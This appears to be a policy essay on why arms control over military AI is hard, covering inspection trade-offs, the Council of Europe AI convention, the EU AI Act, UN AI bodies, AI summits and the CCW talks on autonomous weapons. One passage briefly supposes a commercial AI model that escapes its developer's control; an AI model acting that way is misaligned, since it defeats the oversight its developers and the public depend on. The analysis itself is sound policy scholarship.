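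WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) concludes that the meeting produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks. The summit therefore addressed a military question but set no limits. Limiting warheads would require counting Chinese weapons, and China has never let foreign inspectors do that.

### Why inspection can wreck a deal

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often keep the same balance between them with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the cost of the world's militaries at $2.7 trillion in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of global output, and ask why governments so seldom agree to save some of it. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation, but they find it incomplete because a government that wasn't cheating could let its rival inspect. However, inspectors also see things unrelated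 to compliance, so a visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles may also show them the best way to attack it.

Their model has one country that might arm and another that watches it. For a deal to hold, the watcher must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other country would not try it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. With some of their symbols simplified, it is

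δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is what the cheat gains from acquiring the new weapon, compared with what it would get if caught and punished. λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, k is the cost of the work, and δ reduces the value of anything that comes a round later. S, on the left, is the value the deal saves by avoiding war or an arms race, and so the most the watcher can offer as a reward for good behaviour. The cheat loses this reward if the weapon appears or if the watcher detects the work before then, which it does with probability τ.

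Better monitoring raises τ and makes the condition easier to meet. But if the extra monitoring comes from inspectors, it also improves the watcher's prospects in a war. Beyond a certain point, the watcher gains more by attacking, or by building weapons suited to what it has learned, than by keeping the deal. This security requirement sets a maximum for τ, while the transparency requirement sets a minimum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. If satellites and spies already provide the minimum, the two countries can make a deal without inspectors. If inspections exposed nothing of military use, rivals in the model could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

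An illustration with invented numbers shows the conflict more simply. A deal is worth 10 to a government, and undetected cheating by its rival would cost it 30. Inspection detects cheating with probability p. The government must accept equally thorough inspections in return, which expose its secrets at a cost of 6p. If it cautiously assumes that the rival will cheat, its expected loss is

30(1 − p) + 6p = 30 − 24p

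The deal is worthwhile only if this loss is below 10, so p must exceed about 0.83. If inspectors detect cheating half the time, the loss is 18, well above that limit. If the loss from exposure is 12p, the total loss is 30 − 18p. Even when inspectors detect every violation, the total is 12, so no value of p makes the deal worthwhile. This example is harsher than Coe and Vaynman's model, where the fear of detection can deter the rival from cheating at all. But it shows why negotiators care about details such as covers on warheads, which reduce what an inspection exposes without making the count less accurate.

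### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so limits on air forces or armies would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far some stocks of war material had run down. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

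After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed to see the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and the security office that both hid his weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Captured recordings show Iraqi officials worrying that the inspections would threaten the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed visits to these sites, which many American officials took as proof that it was hiding weapons.

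Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is probably too strong. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 with much wider access, including to the palaces, but the United States invaded four months later.

The clearest success is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites could not reliably find these missiles because they moved on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. In later talks its negotiators asked for regular access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided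 that their generals' secrecy did more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases were important. The figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused, since rivals also refuse limits when they expect to win a race or plan to start a war.

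The end of New START only partly fits the model. When Putin suspended the treaty, he complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases that Ukraine had just attacked with drones, allegedly with Western help. His complaint matches the fear of exposure in the model. But the treaty had survived twelve years under the same inspection rules, and the main change was the war.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

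The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In 2023, Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, set out to explain why. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so a negotiator learns little from hearing that a technology is dual-use. Vaynman and Volpe ask two more precise questions about the technology.

How much inspection an arms limit needs depends partly on how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses. If the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. The difficulty depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both versions come from the same production process, where their owners keep them, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon.

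The other factor is integration, Vaynman and Volpe's term for how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses spread furthest. An inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory may learn about dozens of other products and how many weapons the country could make in a war.

They sorted 24 military technologies by these two variables. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases:

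| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects (2 cases), such as long-range missiles from 1970 | Modest prospects (16 cases), such as warships and tanks |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects (6 cases), such as nuclear technology | "Dead zone" (5 cases), such as cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology |

Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" covers technologies for which countries need intrusive inspections but also have the most to lose from them. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Space technology moved into this zone as it developed. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also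 wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. At one point the Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not prove that it wasn't one.

The two theories give different reasons for the 1972 agreement limiting long-range missiles, after a proposed freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise a change in the rockets. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union was putting its military missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. Better satellites and the change in the rockets both made the missiles easier to count, and one agreement is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

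Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves, and five cases is a small sample for declaring a whole category hopeless. They also set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology, so a favourable technology does not guarantee a deal. Long-range missiles are in the best category, but the last treaty that limited them has expired.

### Inspecting software

Limits on military AI are hard to verify, and inspections could expose military secrets. One version of a drone might need an operator to approve the target, while another can attack without approval. The two may have the same body, camera and explosive, and differ only in their software. An inspector would have to examine the code to tell them apart, and might still be unsure afterwards, because a trained model's behaviour is hard to predict from its contents. The examination could also teach the inspector how the drone recognises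 a tank, and therefore how to disguise one.

Even a perfect inspection of a weapon's software might be out of date the same day. An army could install the approved software for the visit, change it once the inspectors had left, and copy the new version to a thousand drones without building a factory or moving anything a satellite could see. By contrast, a country that wanted to put more warheads on its missiles under New START had to send crews to open each missile.

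In the invented example, these changes to the software limit p. If inspectors can never do better than 0.7, the expected loss is 13.2 even with the lower cost of exposure, and the deal fails. Reading the code would probably also raise the cost of exposure. Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion and expect the problem to remain even after governments better understand what military AI can do.

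Coe and Vaynman suggest several ways to ease the trade-off, but these would help less with software. Better satellites helped monitor missiles, but they cannot detect a software update. A neutral body could examine the code and report only whether it complied. Both armies would have to trust that body with some of their most valuable secrets, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives them reason not to.

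Some promises about military AI can work without inspection, because the model also allows a deal when cheating gains little. This may be why Biden and Xi could affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons without any means of checking it. Few leaders want software to start a nuclear war, so G is small and τ can be close to zero. A similar promise about drones would be much harder to keep, because enemy jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and the drone can then keep fighting only if it can select and attack targets without approval.

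### Limits on what others can see

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, is more hopeful because he does not think governments' interests are fixed. In 2019 he argued from nuclear history that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon even when it has great military value. He also argued that organised groups of experts can prepare governments for arms control before politicians are interested. If armies came to regard some uses of AI as reckless, they would gain less by cheating and need less inspection. Maas is less confident about human control, because complex systems have accidents that their operators neither foresee nor understand in time. The nuclear record partly supports him, but nuclear inspectors also had physical material they could measure.

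Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, two American defence analysts, asked in 2022 when limits on military AI would be both desirable and feasible. They think agreements have a better chance when the weapon seems horrible or has little military use, when the rule is clear, and when only a few countries need to join. Verification helps, but some bans have held without inspectors, such as the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, though few armies had much need for them. For governments that want to check compliance, Scharre and Lamberth suggest inspections, controls on computing hardware, and limits on the physical features or visible behaviour of AI systems.

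A limit on physical features might ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Foreign intelligence services would have some chance of seeing whether a new bomber had a cockpit. Russia would probably object, since it has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with no crew.

A limit on behaviour might require armed drones to stay a set distance from another country's warships. The ship's captain could check this by radar, without anyone having to reveal code. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked in much the same way, though in 1972 the American negotiators refused to accept a fixed distance. The US Navy might refuse again if the distance kept its drones away from Chinese ships near Taiwan.

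Vaynman and Volpe also recommend rules about conduct for technologies in the dead zone. They admit that other countries can respond only after a violation, when the damage may already be done. Waiting is tolerable if one drone flies too close to a ship, but not if a swarm sinks it.

An army's conduct also does not show who made its decisions. A drone strike on a column of trucks looks the same from outside whether an officer or the software chose the target. Rules about conduct could therefore limit where and when armies use autonomous weapons, but they could not confirm the human involvement that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on. An army could record who approved each strike and produce the record after a disputed one, but the other side would have to trust that nobody had altered it.

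## AI treaties and summits that leave defence out

Most governments have avoided the problem of inspecting military software by leaving defence out of their AI agreements. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the EU's AI Act and the UN's new panel and dialogue all explicitly exclude military uses. The AI summits held since 2023 have no such exclusion but have mostly left military uses to other forums. The exact wording of each exclusion matters most for systems that both soldiers and civilians use.

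### A treaty on rights, without armies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its framework convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations.

The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to keep its public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights and to try to prevent anyone from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, including independent courts. Parties must also manage the risks of AI systems, including by requiring tests before first use where appropriate, and consider whether some uses need a ban. If a benefits office used AI to reject claims, for example, the party would have to ensure that claimants had enough information to contest the decision and somewhere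 to complain.

These duties leave governments a lot of freedom. The Council of Europe notes in its explanatory report that a party may rely on laws it already has, and that the convention creates no new human rights. For private companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

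Article 3 treats national security and national defence differently. Paragraph 2 does not require a party to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. Paragraph 4 excludes national defence from the convention without conditions, though other international law still applies, according to the explanatory report. An intelligence agency's program for searching citizens' messages would come under paragraph 2, while an army's program for choosing targets would come under paragraph 4.

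Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls paragraph 2 a "blanket exemption". That slightly overstates it, given the conditions, but the convention does not define national security, so governments have wide discretion over what counts. The convention still covers dual-use systems whose intended use is unrelated to national security, and ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

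The convention is binding and covers surveillance and human rights, but it leaves out military questions entirely. Like the Shenzhen understanding, it does not fit the idea that political questions are harder to agree on than military ones. Which questions are easier to agree on seems to depend on which governments are negotiating. Most of the convention's negotiators already had similar human rights laws, but several had armies they did not want an outside body to discuss.

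### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention is a binding treaty, but it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. Unless some of them do, the three member ratifications will have to come from other members, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. China and Russia have not signed.

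*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, discusses the delay using an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. He calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a treaty in form but so far mainly lets governments express support. They gain the reputational benefit as soon as they sign. Ratifying takes more work at home and would also help create a Conference of the Parties, where governments would discuss how to interpret the convention and how well they were implementing it. Portfolio suggests that the prospect of this conference makes some governments cautious, though it could not punish anyone.

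The treaty's compliance checks are mild. Each party would report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and would appoint an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. No foreign inspectors would visit. Even so, governments have been slow to commit to a treaty that exempts their armies and lets them use existing laws to comply. Leaving defence out may be necessary for so many states to reach a binding agreement, but it has not been enough to bring one into force.

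### When soldiers and police use the same system

The EU's AI Act (2024) is a law rather than an agreement with other powers, but the governments of 27 countries helped negotiate it, and it applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so it covers a private contractor that serves only the army.

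The word "exclusively" matters when a system has more than one kind of user. Suppose a company makes software that picks out people in drone footage. If it sells the software only to armies, the Act does not apply. If it also sells the same product to the police, the company must meet the Act's requirements for that product, and the police must follow the rules on using it. Soldiers can still use it without following those rules. If an army lends its own version to the police to search a crowd, the police must make sure the software complies before they use it. If an army buys the civilian version and adapts it for targeting, that use is outside the Act. The Act's preamble sets out each of these situations.

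Civilian rules reach some military systems indirectly. A soldier may well be using software whose maker had to document its data and test its accuracy before selling it to the police. But those tests cover only the civilian task, and software that reliably finds lost hikers may be very bad at telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle. A company that finds the requirements burdensome could also avoid them by making a separate version only for armies.

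### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations deals with military and civilian AI separately. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a resolution that explicitly excludes civilian AI. Eight months later it set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, and its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits both to "the non-military domain".

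The restriction to non-military AI became firmer as diplomats negotiated. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier UN agreement from which the panel and dialogue came. In the next draft, the resolution itself focused on non-military AI and did not "touch" military development or use. The July 2025 draft extended the restriction to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. The final resolution, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August, kept this wording. The July change mattered most because, under the earlier wording, a panel member could have argued that the panel was free to study armies even though the resolution didn't deal with them.

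The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any country. It publishes a yearly report that can be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The dialogue lasts up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary. It may cover subjects including safe systems, human rights and human oversight, so governments can discuss some political questions there.

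The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and 163 country delegations. By either count, far more countries attended than have endorsed any AI summit's statement.

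The meeting produced a summary and several proposals but no commitments. The co-chairs recorded support for narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and for protecting human rights and children. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a pledge on child safety. A proposed "Dialogue of Dialogues" would link the many existing talks on AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that this could strengthen smaller countries' collective position, though it could not counter American and Chinese dominance.

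Even with defence excluded, participants wanted different things. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the meeting, governments put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), which carries the UN's press release. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. The joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! also found that the statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace. It sees wider access to the technology as the one theme that could lead to real commitments. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs will have to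 go slightly beyond writing a summary and negotiate "common understandings" on priorities among governments.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits began in November 2023, when the British government invited 27 other countries and the EU to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. Their declaration warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm and singled out hacking and biotechnology. On the second day a smaller group of countries, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments would help test new models for risks, including those to national security.

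| Summit | Main subject of the statement | Who endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and its benefits | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes |

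None of these statements is binding. The most specific promises came from 16 companies, including one from China, which agreed at Seoul to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Ministers at the same summit said they would work on their own thresholds. One of the dangers they named was a model that could help "non-state actors" make chemical or biological weapons. The ministers therefore addressed a military danger, but only where terrorists or criminals had the weapons.

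In Paris the French hosts broadened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the main statement. The British government complained partly that the statement did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. A group of governments issued a separate declaration on human control of weapons that week.

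The New Delhi summit's declaration promoted wider access to AI through voluntary projects, and both the United States and China endorsed it. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it did not subject the country to any such governance.

The summits began with a narrow focus on the danger of the most advanced models. They later added countries and civilian subjects but did not move towards defence. As the agenda widened, that danger received less attention.

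### The safety institutes

Technical work moved to a smaller group that did not include China. Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect such institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

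The members have run the same tests on the same models in several languages. They found early on that small differences in method could change the results, which matters for any international limit based on test scores. In 2025 they moved on to testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and included tests of hacking.

The network deals with technical safety, but some of its members work closely with their defence ministries. In the week of the San Francisco meeting, the American institute set up a task force with the Defense Department and other agencies to test how models could affect national security. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would work with the defence ministry's laboratory. The American institute became CAISI that June, and at the end of the year the network replaced "safety"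 in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

The same specialists may discuss testing methods with foreign colleagues and dangerous results with their own armed forces. The network is therefore a poor example of a technical field kept separate from military questions. This overlap also helps to explain why the group has stayed small. Britain can discuss hacking tests with Canada or Japan because they already share military secrets or are close partners, whereas China would be a likely target of any hacking capabilities the tests revealed.

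### Why governments leave defence out

Sometimes the body that writes the rules has no authority over defence. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from its work, and its AI convention repeats that wording. The Council was founded a month after NATO, and some of its first members, such as Sweden, were not in the alliance. In the EU, member states keep sole responsibility for national security. A text published by EU Monitor on the EU's position towards the convention cites the treaty article that guarantees this.

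Governments also want to protect secrets. Civilian AI laws work largely by making companies document how a system was built and show the record to a regulator. For a targeting system, that record would include what the system looks for and where it fails. The information that proves compliance would also help an enemy, which is a smaller version of the problem Coe and Vaynman described. Secrecy is a weaker reason to exempt a military hospital's scheduling software, which both exclusions could also cover.

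Another reason is that a narrower agreement attracts more countries. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the convention's exemptions as the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". At the UN, the civilian resolution passed without a vote, while Russia and North Korea voted against the military one. Agreement is hard even on civilian AI. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock called finding common ground among 193 states "almost impossible". Nobody can know which countries would have stayed away if these agreements had covered armies, but the United States later refused to sign the fairly mild Paris statement, which suggests that some would have been easily put off.

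Finally, officials can point to other forums, such as the UN talks on autonomous weapons and the separate summits on military AI. The AI Act's preamble describes international law as the better framework for AI systems used with lethal force. This is partly reasonable, because a regulator who checks toys and hiring software knows little about when a commander may attack a bridge. But a separate forum justifies leaving a subject out only if it can produce rules, and the weapons talks in Geneva in November 2026 led only to two more years of talks.

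### Whether the exemptions cover the worst dangers

Critics object that these agreements exempt AI that may kill people, even though they regulate lesser harms such as wrongly refused loans. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Guterres made a related point when he opened the July dialogue. He said the meeting was about civilian AI, "but AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield.

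Defenders of the exemptions point out that other laws still apply to the exempt uses. Armies must follow the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians whatever technology carries them out, and security agencies must respect human rights treaties. But those laws do not require what is most useful in the civilian rules, such as a documented assessment of a model's risks before anyone uses it. Testing a model beforehand could prevent a strike that a court might only rule unlawful years later.

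A second reply is that some of the worst dangers come from outside the military. A commercial model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, or that escapes its developer's control, is a civilian product, and civilian rules can apply to it before release. The military exemption matters little for these dangers. The critics' objection to it is much stronger for autonomous weapons and AI in military command, which need not involve a civilian product.

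Critics also worry that governments will stretch "national security" to cover protesters or journalists. In 2020 EU judges limited such claims, ruling that governments that made telephone companies hand over customers' data could not escape EU privacy law merely by invoking national security. The AI Act may make it harder for judges to do this, since its national security exclusion applies to any kind of body doing the work, including a private company acting for a spy agency.

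Governments could, in principle, narrow the exemptions later. A party to the convention may already apply it to its own security services, and the parties can discuss amendments once it is in force. Adding defence would be harder because the Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence from its remit. The UN General Assembly may reconsider the mandate of its AI panel and dialogue when it reviews its wider digital agreement in the session that begins in September 2027. To let either body address military AI, it would have to reverse a restriction that diplomats tightened over successive drafts in 2025.

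## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments that leave defence out of their civilian AI rules can point to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the longest attempt to agree binding rules for military AI. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. The limits are in the convention's five protocols, which cover munitions whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind, and explosives left behind after a war.

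A state that joins the convention must accept at least two of its protocols but can choose which ones. Russia and the United States could therefore let others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and then decline to join it. They have still resisted letting one be adopted, presumably because they expect it to put pressure on them even if they don't join.

### From informal meetings to an agreed text

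Experts met informally once a year from 2014 to 2016. The convention's members then set up the expert group, which began work in November 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should check that a new weapon is lawful and consider whether terrorists might acquire it, and policymakers should avoid describing the technology as though it were a person. A government could endorse all eleven principles and still build any weapon it considered lawful.

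In 2021 several delegations, especially India's and Cuba's, objected to most of a draft report, and the Belgian chair had to issue it as his own summary. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says this left that year's Review Conference, which members hold every five years, with little to build on. In 2022 the United States and five partners proposed a list of good practices, while twelve other delegations, including Argentina and the Philippines, called for a binding instrument. Both proposals are in the archive of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. In 2023 fourteen delegations submitted a complete draft protocol.

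The expert group's 2023 mandate avoided this dispute by calling for "elements of an instrument" without specifying what kind. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined the states' proposals into one draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings. At the start of the March 2026 session, just over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, more than 70 were ready by the end of that week, after a group of African states joined them.

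The group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September. The text describes what the weapons are, requires control and human judgment so that their use complies with the law, and lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. In den Bosch presented it a week later at a preparatory meeting and called it "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. France listed what was still missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission. Both omissions matter because software is easy to change after a review.

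### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member, has voted on a resolution each autumn since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations open to all states |
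| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiate rules |

The total hardly changed, but the later votes mean more because states were endorsing a stronger request. The most important shift was by the United States, which voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, under Biden, and against those of 2025 and 2026, under Trump. Israel moved from abstaining to voting against. India moved at least partly the other way, voting against in 2023 but not since. In October 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China abstained, as it had in 2023.

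These resolutions are not binding. A government also risks little by voting for negotiations in New York if it expects Russia to prevent them in Geneva.

### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Most supporters want a two-part rule that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning those whose effects users cannot predict and those designed or used to attack people directly. For the others, it would limit the kinds of target, the area and time in which they operate, and the situations in which armies may use them. It would also require that a person supervise them and be able to step in.

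A gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a warship would remain legal under this rule because it attacks objects, protects a small area and usually operates far from civilians. A sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters a strip of land would be illegal even if it never missed. A drone would also be illegal if it kept learning during its mission and might start to attack kinds of vehicles that nobody had tested it on.

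The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has a similar plan, but it would also ban systems that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Some governments use the same two-part structure for a much weaker rule, banning only autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing humanitarian law, which are already illegal. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the November conference, described its future work in roughly these terms, saying it would clarify which weapons "can be prohibited under international humanitarian law", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Diplomats could therefore agree to "prohibitions and regulations" without banning any weapon that is legal to use today.

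### One drone under two wordings

Campaigners have used the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013. The Pentagon's policy, first issued in 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An army could satisfy one of these similar-sounding standards without satisfying the other.

Suppose an officer sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres of farmland for six hours. The drone carries a small warhead and a program that recognises armoured vehicles, and it attacks any it finds without human approval. The officer has read a report of enemy tanks in the area and knows that the program did well in tests. Enemy jamming will probably cut the radio link.

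This mission could meet the American standard. The officer chose the area, the time and the type of target, and judged that an attack there would be lawful. The Pentagon's wording concerns judgment over the use of force, which an officer can exercise before launch, so nobody has to watch the drone or approve each strike. The word "appropriate" also allows the required amount of judgment to vary, so an army could demand less of an officer hunting tanks on a battlefield than of one working near a town.

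"Meaningful human control" would depend on what the officer could still know or change in the fifth hour of the flight. The officer would not know if a farmer was towing away an abandoned tank or a column of refugees had stopped beside one, and could not call the drone back if the link had failed. To restore control, the army might shorten the flight to 20 minutes, reduce the area to one field under observation, or make the drone return when it loses contact. Some supporters of the phrase would accept these limits as meaningful control, while others would want a person to approve every attack.

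The drone might satisfy both standards in an empty desert. It would probably fail both over a crowded town, because an officer who sent it there would be ignoring the duty to take precautions. The wording matters most in places like farmland, where there are some civilians and the officer's information becomes less reliable every hour.

The expert group tried to combine the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In 2025 Australia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the ICRC supported this phrase, although Austria and Belgium would have preferred to include "meaningful". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Israel, Russia and the United States objected. Russia thought the phrase was subjective, and the United States said it was new and that humanitarian law did not require it. Italy's delegate said the September 2026 text allows a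 person to exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". The officer with the drone could well claim indirect control under that wording.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) brought the conference a proposal to start negotiations on binding rules. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

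Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning, Monday 16 November. It objected to the role of observers, including the EU and campaign groups, in the debate and demanded that they speak only at the end. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state supported this. Australia had already protested against attempts to exclude observers a year earlier, in a paper to the CCW (2025) on behalf of 49 other states. Thoni moved the talks behind closed doors for most of the week. Delegates could then discuss the weapons without an agreed agenda, but they never reviewed how well members were applying the convention's existing rules.

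Russia's stated position had not changed since September, when its delegate said there was no convincing reason for new limits and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. It had a practical interest in the outcome, since the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. Israel opposed binding rules as well. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey were also resisting (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*), though none of those four had voted against negotiations in New York the month before.

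China's position was less clear. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, calls it "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In September China's delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, which committed China to very little. In 2018 China had said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its narrow definition covered only systems that nobody can stop once they have started, which few armies would want.

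Ukraine had the most immediate interest in the subject, because it relies on drones to hold off a larger army and Russia uses them against its soldiers and towns. It signed the Australian protest about observers. But when Brazil and four partners told the CCW (2025) that 44 delegations were ready to negotiate on the draft text, Ukraine was not one of them. This is consistent with Ukraine wanting Russia held to account but having good reason to avoid limits on its own defences, though a missing signature is weak evidence of a government's view.

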